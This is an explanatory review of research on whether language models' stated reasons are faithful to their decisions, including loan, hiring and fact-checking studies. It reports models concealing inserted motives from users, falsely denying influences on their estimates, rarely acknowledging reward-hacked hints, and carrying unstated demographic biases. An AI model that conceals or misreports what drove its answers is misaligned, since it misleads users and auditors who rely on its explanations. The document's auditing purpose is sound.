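A loan decision usually requires a choice between two answers, but people can give an opinion about taxation without making such a choice. Röttger and colleagues therefore also asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the Political Compass propositions. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 200.

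GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the open-ended one. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This pattern looks more like a general tendency to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing an essay, than random instability, though the experiment doesn't show which tendency is responsible.

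The open-ended texts did not reveal fixed opinions either. GPT-3.5 took opposite sides on 13 propositions depending on how the request was worded, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice version. Mistral did so on 10, compared with 14. The open-ended prompts also required a "clear stance", so the models still were not free to be neutral, even without a list of options. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting of interest and limiting any claim to that setting.

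Later work has not settled how much the format distorts the answers, or in which direction. *GYROval* contrasts Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that answers drifted towards random with Kabir and colleagues' finding that cultural alignment effects grew stronger once models no longer had to pick from a closed list. A forced choice might therefore understate a leaning in one study and create one in another. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues for open questions in simulations of public opinion, partly because they can bring out positions that the designer of a fixed list did not foresee.

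*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced-choice format because its experiments involve millions of responses, which makes long answers to every item impractical. The paper concedes that fixed options miss much of a model's reasoning, but cites evidence from Rozado that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. This supports comparing models on similar tests, but it would not rule out a distortion shared by all the questionnaires, such as a tendency to agree with any statement presented.

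### Whether many choices add up to coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues defend forced choices on different grounds. They argue that a large set of answers can reveal an order that noise could not produce, even though a single answer may be noisy. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They typically asked each question ten times, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

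They then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is:

`P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))`

Here Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If x averages one unit more than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A good fit means one ranking accounts for most of the choices.

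The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models chose x over y, y over z and then z over x in less than 1% of triples, whereas random choices would produce such cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

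In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They ask instead whether the preferences still hold when one option gets better. A model that prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome should also choose an excellent generator over that outcome.

They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept the 100 sets, or "ladders", that passed their checks. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven versions over one alternative. A curve passed only if it never fell as the statement became more desirable.

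Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The models had not misjudged which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. A separate test found a statistically reliable trend in 77.2% of curves. Six models ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | No dip, reasoning off | No dip, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
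|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than scale does. Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six models, sharply in the smallest GPT-5.4, but it also reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend in all six. A flat curve has no dips, so a model that rejects every version of a statement, from the worst to the best, passes the test. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat average curves. A flat curve can be sensible, since no generator is worth a child's life, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps the seven versions in order. Some of the improvement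 from reasoning may therefore reflect flatter curves.

The test is also strict because one dip in six steps fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, about an 8% chance of a dip at each step would be enough to lower the pass rate to 59.5%. A dip also need not be a cycle. A model that chooses a statement in both orders at one level, but in only one order at the next, fails the test without ever choosing the alternative more often than the statement. Low scores here are therefore compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' report that cycles are rare.

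The two studies conflict more directly about the effect of model size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model had fewer dips than the largest, with or without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues caution that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Still, their results count against the simple rule that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

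The evidence supports using many counterbalanced choices to describe a model's broad tendencies and to predict its answers to similar forced questions. The evidence is much weaker for inferring a value from a single choice, especially a close one. A consistent ranking also doesn't solve the problem of the missing opt-out.

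## Whether the reason was written before or after the decision

A stated reason could have influenced the verdict only if the model wrote the reason first. The order of the fields in the answer schema indicates which came first, but it can mislead if the model generates hidden reasoning or doesn't write from left to right.

### The two orders as probabilities

Let x be the loan application together with the prompt, v the verdict and r the stated reason. A verdict-first schema makes the model draw a verdict from the application alone, and then a reason that follows both:

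`v ~ P(v | x), then r ~ P(r | x, v)`

The sign ~ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". A reason-first schema reverses the draws:

`r ~ P(r | x), then v ~ P(v | x, r)`

In probability theory, these are two ways of splitting up the same joint distribution. But a language model's answers may differ between the two schemas, because the prompts differ and nothing in the model forces the two sets of predictions to agree.

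Suppose the model denies the loan in 55% of runs with a verdict-first schema. With a reason-first schema, it cites debt in 70% of runs and steady income in the other 30%. It denies the loan 95% of the time after citing debt and 10% of the time after citing income. The overall denial rate is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 69.5%.

In this example, the reason strongly affects the verdict. If the model instead denied the loan about 70% of the time after either reason, the odds of denial would depend almost entirely on the application, not on the stated reason. A single record with the reason written first would look the same in both cases.

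An auditor can test whether the words of the stated reason affect the decision by running the same application many times. Without hidden reasoning, the runs are identical until the software draws different tokens. If denials are more common after remarks about debt, and there are enough runs to rule out chance, the difference must have come from the words of the reason. The same pattern across different applications would be much weaker evidence, since large debts could produce both the remark and the denial.

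Even so, the reason's content may not be the part that mattered. A reason that begins "Denied because of" has already given the verdict, so the rest of the reason comes after the verdict even when the formal answer comes last.

### Reasons for a choice that chance made

Suppose a model that gives its verdict before its reason sees the same loan application in 100 runs and denies it in 55. Its internal state just before the verdict was the same in every run, so the 55 denials and 45 approvals differ only because of the random draw. "High debt relative to income" may correctly describe what raises the probability of denial to 55%, but it can't explain why a particular run ended in a denial.

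*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates the point with a guessing game. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received ten numbered options and instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options.

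The models' answers were consistent with the secret choice when it was written in the conversation. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the software drew a choice and added it to the conversation, the models' later answers matched it in about 99% of cases.

The models' explanations also supported whichever option the software had already drawn. When Shkolnikov put both a choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, the models repeated that reason. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report as proof that the choice or the reason already existed.

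The experiment rules out a hidden choice specific to one run, but not a strong preference shared by all runs. If a model denies a loan 99.9% of the time, something in the application and the model made denial nearly certain, and a reason written afterwards could describe it accurately. There is less for a reason to explain when the model's decisions are split more evenly between approval and denial.

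Sampling can also pick an answer that the model ranked lower. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the models answered a yes-or-no question about an equipment log. The sampling settings usually made the false answer impossible, but left it available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models often ranked the true answer higher. Under a verdict-first schema, the model would then have to give a reason for the answer it had ranked lower.

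### Handing a model a verdict it did not give

Psychologists test people's reasons by secretly switching their choices. In the original experiments on *choice blindness*, people chose between photographs of faces, received the one they had rejected, and often explained why they had preferred it.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot responses. On four of each participant's 20 trials, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected response as the participant's choice. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 switches. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as specific and accurate, although that response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

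Wu then ran a version with 15 language models. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. The experimenter then misstated the choice, for example by replying "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B, and asked the model to elaborate. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation, so the model only had to check that answer to find the error.

Nine models accepted a choice falsely attributed to them at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen B because B steered the discussion towards a solution. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

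In another condition, the first answer contained only the letter of the choice. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the error almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the false claim with the wording of their earlier reasons instead of monitoring their own judgment. DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons before it answers, but Wu removed that text from the conversation, so the letter was almost the only evidence left against the experimenter's claim.

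Some of these models may have detected the error and accepted it anyway. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but argued for the other response, 13 models abandoned their choice at a median rate of 91.4%. When models are this compliant, their acceptance of a false statement is weak evidence that they failed to detect it.

Wu also reports that models accepted false choices more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak when the model had disagreed with the human annotators, which only roughly indicates how close the model's decision was.

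Labelling a choice as the model's own can make the model defend it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it was shown as the model's own, but that this bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In a verdict-first record, the model always has its own verdict in its context when it begins the reason.

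The swapped-verdict tests show that some models can argue fluently for a verdict they never gave, so a fluent reason is poor evidence that the model had that reason when it decided. The tests can't show that the reasons models give for their real verdicts are false, because a model that can argue for either verdict may still have decided for the reason it states.

### Changing the order of the fields

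If writing a reason helps a model decide, accuracy might improve when the output schema puts the reason before the verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) compared both orders on 500 factual claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Each of the three models tested had about eight billion parameters. The models received a claim with the relevant evidence and returned a true-or-false verdict and a short justification in JSON.

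| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and with 500 claims, differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-8B also ran with hidden reasoning switched on, so it wrote that reasoning before either field. This may be why the order made little difference to it.

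The two orders can have similar accuracy and still produce different verdicts. Qwen3-8B got 10.5% of the claims wrong in one order and 12.0% in the other. If it got entirely different claims wrong each time, the verdicts differed on 22.5% of all claims. To find out whether field order matters, an auditor has to compare the verdicts case by case, and also run each order twice to see how many verdicts change when the order stays the same.

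LLaDA-8B is a *masked diffusion model*, which can fill in words in any order rather than from left to right. It starts with a row of blanks, 64 in this experiment, and at each step predicts what belongs in each one. It then fills in the blank it is most confident about and repeats. Any word can therefore depend on words that come after it in the finished text.

Devasier found that LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps, even when instructed to justify its answer first. The justification came before the verdict in the finished output, but the model had written most of it after filling in the verdict.

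Delaying LLaDA's verdict did not improve its accuracy. When Devasier kept the verdict blank until the model had filled in half of the other text, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 79.2%, and at 90% it fell to 71.9%. The model often favoured the correct verdict early on, then moved away from it as errors built up in the justification. Waiting for 25% of the text made no difference, but that is only 16 tokens, most of which were JSON punctuation and field names.

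Devasier also filled in the wrong verdict and had LLaDA generate the accompanying justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the imposed verdict and supported the right one. It supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic in 37% of cases and with invented facts in 13%, and the remaining 6% fit none of these categories. When the imposed verdict was "false" for the claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, LLaDA wrote that the real date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

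These bad justifications could mislead the model that wrote them. Devasier gave them back to LLaDA with the verdict blank and words such as "true" and "supported" hidden. LLaDA chose the right verdict only 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when given justifications by human fact-checkers. So the model usually settled its verdict before the justification, but would follow the justification if it had to decide afterwards.

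Only some of these results carry over to models that write left to right. LLaDA can often judge a claim correctly before it has written a justification, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence and there are two possible answers. This doesn't show that a left-to-right model does the same. When the schema puts the reason first, a left-to-right model can't write its verdict early, so any early decision would have to exist in its internal state. The harm from waiting may not carry over either, because holding one blank open disrupts the order in which LLaDA would normally write.

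### Looking for the verdict inside the model

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for an early decision in left-to-right models by examining the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They had five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models reason step by step before answering four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a social action is acceptable.

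The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged these activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for the questions it answered "no". The result is a *probe*, a direction in the space of activations. The more closely the activations for a new question point in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

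They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgments, between 0.81 and 0.96 on the plausibility of sentences about sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

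Predicting a model's answer with a probe doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The models answered most questions correctly, so a probe that detects whether a sentence is anachronistic will usually predict the answer too. Cox and colleagues accept that their probes probably pick up general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer. In the loan case, a probe that detected "risky applicant" might predict the denial very well, but the model might still approve the loan after writing a favourable reason.

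They tested this by changing the models' written reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairings. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on anachronisms. The models rarely needed written reasoning for those questions but often followed it when it was wrong, so a model can have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change it afterward.

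The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same strength. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, stated that he is a basketball player and answered accordingly. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement.

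Cox and colleagues argue that such cases show a targeted effect on the answer, since a model that had merely broken down would not invent such convenient facts. But many of the changed answers came with incoherent reasoning. Cox and colleagues classified a random sample of 200 steered responses twice, and in the first round they judged 108 to have both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have affected the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

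The evidence was weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Probes predicted its answers less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering rarely changed them. The researchers suspect that models trained this way work out more of the answer in the written text, but they tested only one.

In school arithmetic, the answer is rarely available early in a model's working. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes stopping two small Qwen models after each step and asking for the answer. After the first step, they could give fewer than 4% of the answers they would eventually get right. A model may also need such steps to decide whether an applicant's repayments exceed a third of her income, but it may not need them to decide whether her letter seems trustworthy.

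The same work reports that a model reading a completed chain of steps tends to take its answer from an explicit statement such as "the answer is 12", even if the steps lead to a different answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that deleting such statements hardly lowered accuracy, and that swapping the answer words in the text led the model to the wrong answer only 6% to 8% of the time. The first two findings are compatible, because a model could copy a stated answer when there is one and rely on the rest of the text when there isn't. The low rate after swapping is harder to reconcile with simple copying. An auditor can find out what a particular model does by removing any mention of the verdict from the reason before the model continues.

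In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), activations in the first few tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, but a model could show signs of likely success without having picked an option. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe aimed more directly at the moment of decision. It labels each sentence of the reasoning as containing no guess, an intermediate guess or the final guess.

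Probes find information in a model, but they do not trace how the model uses it. A 2025 study at Anthropic tried to do so by mapping the internal steps, or *circuits*, that led to particular answers. Cox and colleagues cite a case from the study in which a model took its answer directly from the prompt and bypassed its written steps. In the study's best-known example, a model solved an addition problem by one method and then described a different one, the method children learn at school.

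The addition example shows that a model's explanation can misdescribe the method it used, but the example covers only one kind of problem and doesn't establish how often this happens. It also shows a weakness in tests based on counterfactual edits. Changing either number changes the sum whichever method the model uses, so an explanation that mentions both numbers would pass even if it misdescribed the method, as this one did.

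### When the model reasons out of sight

When a model generates hidden reasoning, h, before its formatted answer, a verdict-first record comes from three draws:

`h ~ P(h | x), then v ~ P(v | x, h), then r ~ P(r | x, h, v)`

The model can now draw on a written account of its deliberation when it gives its reason. Suppose the hidden text describes the applicant's debts as manageable and her informal style as a sign of carelessness. The reason field could summarise this accurately as "careless application", whereas "high debt" would replace the recorded reason with a different one. If the hidden text described both her debts and her style as problems, "high debt" would leave out her style.

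Even when the reason comes before the verdict in the answer, the model may already have written "deny" in its hidden text. The stated reason would then be a justification for a decision the model had already written down.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how hidden reasoning influences models' answers and how the models later account for that influence. They used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, chosen so that models almost always included one particular item. They then inserted a sentence into the hidden reasoning telling the model to leave that item out, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence itself.

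The inserted motives ranged from plausible, for instance that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, to extreme, such as hatred of humans. The researchers ran each request 100 times per model and condition, then asked why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it repeated the inserted motive and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, plausible motive | Item listed, extreme motive | Disclosed, plausible motive | Disclosed, extreme motive |
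|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text cut the share of lists that included the item by 56 to 93 percentage points. Hidden reasoning can therefore cause a model's answer and is not always a commentary on a decision already made. But the inserted text was an explicit instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that models depend as heavily on the reasoning they write themselves.

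Disclosure depended strongly on the motive. Hao and colleagues emphasise that models concealed the extreme motive in over 90% of cases, but Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible motive 71% of the time. Training that discourages hateful language may explain part of the gap, because a model counted as disclosing the extreme motive only if it repeated a hateful statement as its own.

The disclosure rates for plausible motives may also be too low. The researchers say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, the same as the number of runs with an insertion. That total would include runs in which the item still appeared and there was no omission to explain. If none of those runs counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate among real omissions would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63%. For the extreme motive, the same correction would raise its rate only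 from 5% to 7%.

In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 left Einstein out of a list. In its hidden text for the follow-up question, it wrote that it had omitted him out of resentment of humanity and that the user must not find out, but its visible answer gave the reason as a focus on later work. In another published transcript, the hidden text written alongside the explanation no longer mentioned hatred and instead described the omission as deliberately provocative. An auditor who read only that hidden text would have missed the original motive.

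The system prompt in those transcripts told the model that its hidden reasoning was private, which could encourage concealment. The location of the instruction also mattered. In a separate case study with a list of American presidents, the researchers put the extreme instruction in the user's message instead, and DeepSeek-R1 said it had left out Lincoln because the user asked it to.

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it gave its false explanations. The activations had correlations of up to 0.56 with a direction associated with sycophancy and up to 0.41 with one associated with dishonesty. This is weak evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because these are the highest values among the 50 items and the researchers did not compare them with activations during honest explanations.

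The experiment asked for reasons in a later turn, whereas a reason field is part of the original answer. A model might summarise its hidden reasoning more faithfully when it fills in the field straight away. An auditor could check this by inserting a sentence about writing style into the hidden reasoning for the loan application and seeing whether the reason field mentions style. The check requires a model whose hidden reasoning can be edited, which is why Hao and colleagues left out closed models.

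## Influences that change the verdict but are missing from the reason

In an *omission test*, an auditor makes a counterfactual edit to the input, such as rewriting a loan application more formally. If the verdict changes, the auditor checks whether the stated reason mentions formality. The test doesn't require editing the model's hidden reasoning, which few auditors can do.

The verdicts on a single pair of applications can differ by chance. If a model denies a loan in 55% of runs, two runs on the same unedited application will disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). The auditor therefore needs many applications, each in a formal and an informal version, and has to count how often the verdict changes in each direction.

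Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 such pairs. The model approves only the formal version in 90 pairs and only the informal version in 50, and gives both versions the same verdict in the other 860. The approval rate is four percentage points higher for formal writing. If formality had no effect, the 140 changed verdicts would be expected to split about evenly. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.0007 by *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes.

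Formality may have caused only about 40 of the 140 changes, and the auditor can't tell which ones. In the other 100, nothing is missing from a reason that doesn't mention formality. The auditor can therefore say that the model's reasons tend to omit formality, but usually can't say that a particular reason does.

### Hints in exam questions

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this way of testing written reasoning in 2023. They added cues to difficult reasoning questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

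In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in metadata. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

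Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The most relevant result for short stated reasons comes from a keyword search that found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers. An auditor who sees only the formatted record would miss most of these acknowledgments.

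Hint experiments have become less useful. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent models often ignore the hints, which leaves few changed answers to examine. A planted hint is also more like an exam trick than anything in a real loan application.

### A search for omitted influences

An auditor can test a factor such as formality only after thinking of it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for such factors, which was run on seven models. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students, and wrote out their reasoning with each decision.

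The software groups similar applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers, so it can't just copy the factors they mention.

For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or reverses it. A third model rejects factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidate factors.

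The pipeline then drops any factor that the tested model cites as a justification in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications. Later, it applies the same limit to the pairs where the verdict changed. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it.

The pipeline counts a factor as disclosed even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, and in loan decisions it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If ethnicity changed its verdict anyway, the pipeline would treat this false denial as disclosure. The researchers acknowledge that their filter removes too many factors for Grok, and that the underlying biases still exist.

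The pipeline applies McNemar's test to the remaining factors. If 100 factors had no effect, about five would still look influential by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The pipeline therefore uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of factors, so each of the 100 would need a p-value below 0.0005.

Testing begins with about 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. A clear effect can end the test early, but the early stages demand stronger evidence:

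`z needed now = z needed at the end / √(share of applications used)`

Here z is the size of the effect in standard errors. With 100 factors, the required z is about 7 after a quarter of the applications and about 3.5 at the end. The pipeline also abandons a factor if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, the two rules save about a third of the computation.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

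The pipeline found 52 effects across the three tasks, including several overlapping measures of the same factor. The table groups them:

| Task | Version the models favoured | Models affected, of seven | Increase in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Black candidate, signalled by name or affiliation | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Spanish speaker | 1 | 4.0 points |
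| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Loans | Ethnic minority applicant | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority applicant | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 points |

The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. An effect of three percentage points changes about 30 in every 1,000 decisions.

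The formality result closely matches the fictional loan record. In one pair, an applicant with an income of $197,930 asked Gemma 3 27B for a $73,937 loan to pay for a holiday. The model rejected the casually written request, citing the holiday as a red flag, but approved the formal version on the grounds that his finances outweighed that concern.

Across 1,490 pairs, this model approved formal applications 4.4 percentage points more often than casual ones. The published figures imply that about 130 verdicts changed, with roughly 97 favouring the formal version and 33 the casual one. About half of the changes may therefore be due to chance, but the model cited tone in only 2.4% of the changed cases, far fewer than the remaining half.

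The 30% limit on mentions is harder to defend. If a factor causes only a quarter of the changed verdicts, a model could cite it in all of those cases and still count as leaving it out. A model may also sometimes mention a factor that is labeled "unverbalized". QwQ-32B cited Spanish in 11.8% of the changed hiring cases, and in the pair chosen to illustrate this bias, it listed the candidate's "bilingualism" among her strengths.

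In other cases the model used the same fact to support opposite verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, finding the income suspiciously high for a janitor, but approved the loan when it described him as African American, calling the income strong. Either reason would look sensible to someone who saw only one record.

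All 52 effects passed the corrected test, but only 35 have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, probably because the intervals were calculated as if the two sets of answers were unrelated, which loses the precision gained from pairing them. The reported effect sizes may also be somewhat too high, because a strict test is more likely to detect an effect when chance has exaggerated it.

The hiring results agree with earlier work by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who chose to test race and gender on the same résumés. They found gaps of 6 to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, which the models did not mention in their reasoning. The gaps appeared only when the prompt included realistic details such as company names and locations. An auditor who tests a model with a bare prompt may therefore miss a bias that appears in real use.

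To test whether the pipeline could find known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour 20 factors, either secretly or while stating the bias in its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, all in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because its mention detector flagged related terms in ordinary financial reasoning.

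These results show that the pipeline can separate stated influences from unstated ones. They are weaker evidence that it finds most natural biases, because a direct instruction may shift decisions far more than three points. The search also can't test a factor that no model proposes.

### When the outcome matters to the model

A model's verdict may also depend on its consequences. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimates of unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the causes.

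The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. If the bet steers a share b of the answers to the good side and leaves the rest evenly split, the total share on the good side is p = b + (1 − b)/2. Rearranging gives:

`b = 2p − 1`

Around 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side (b was about 0.8), compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 (b was 0.16).

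Betley and colleagues then estimated how often the models' reasoning hid this influence. Since nobody can tell which individual answers the bet steered, they counted the fewest false denials consistent with the totals. Suppose 90 of 100 answers land on the good side, so the bet steered 80. Of the 90, 20 admit the influence, 15 mention that it is possible, 25 don't mention it and 30 deny it. Even if the bet steered all 60 answers in the first three groups, it must also have steered at least 20 of the 30 that deny it.

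By this method, false denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often acknowledged the influence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million spots to benefit the good cause. Its estimates fell from 54 million to 48, 41 and then 36 million, while it repeatedly stated that it was giving an honest figure.

The researchers attribute such shifts to the model's own values, but the model may just be accommodating the user. The prompt describes one cause as good and the other as bad, so the user's wish is fairly clear. Estimates of giraffe spots are also so uncertain that a model can change its answer a lot without stating anything it has reason to think false.

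In one variant, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, which suggests that accommodating the user explains part of the original bias. Separating the two influences properly would require a user whose wish conflicts with the model's likely values, such as one who wants the money to go to a lobby for factory farming.

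The objection has less force when the user expresses no preference about the outcome. In another experiment, coding agents chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file randomly attributed them to different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each label 25% of the time. OpenAI's agent Codex favoured answers attributed to OpenAI models on a set of general questions, but not on the proofs. Neither agent mentioned using the labels in any of its messages to the user.

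Models also failed to choose at random when users explicitly asked them to. When GPT-5.5 picked between pairs of leisure activities, its earlier ratings of the activities had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked them. Giving it the current time as a source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Betley and colleagues can't fully rule out that the model was steering users towards activities it judged better for them, but the users had asked it not to take any preferences into account.

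For the reader, the source of an influence matters less than whether the explanation mentions it. An estimate presented as neutral is equally misleading whether it was shifted by the model's own values or by a tendency to please the user.

### Three readings of silence

A model that omits formality from its reason for denying a loan may have no access to that influence, may be concealing it, or may have had room for only one factor and chosen debt. The omission test alone can't distinguish these explanations. For example, Gemma was instructed to hide some of its planted biases, but the pipeline reports them the same way as natural biases that a model fails to mention.

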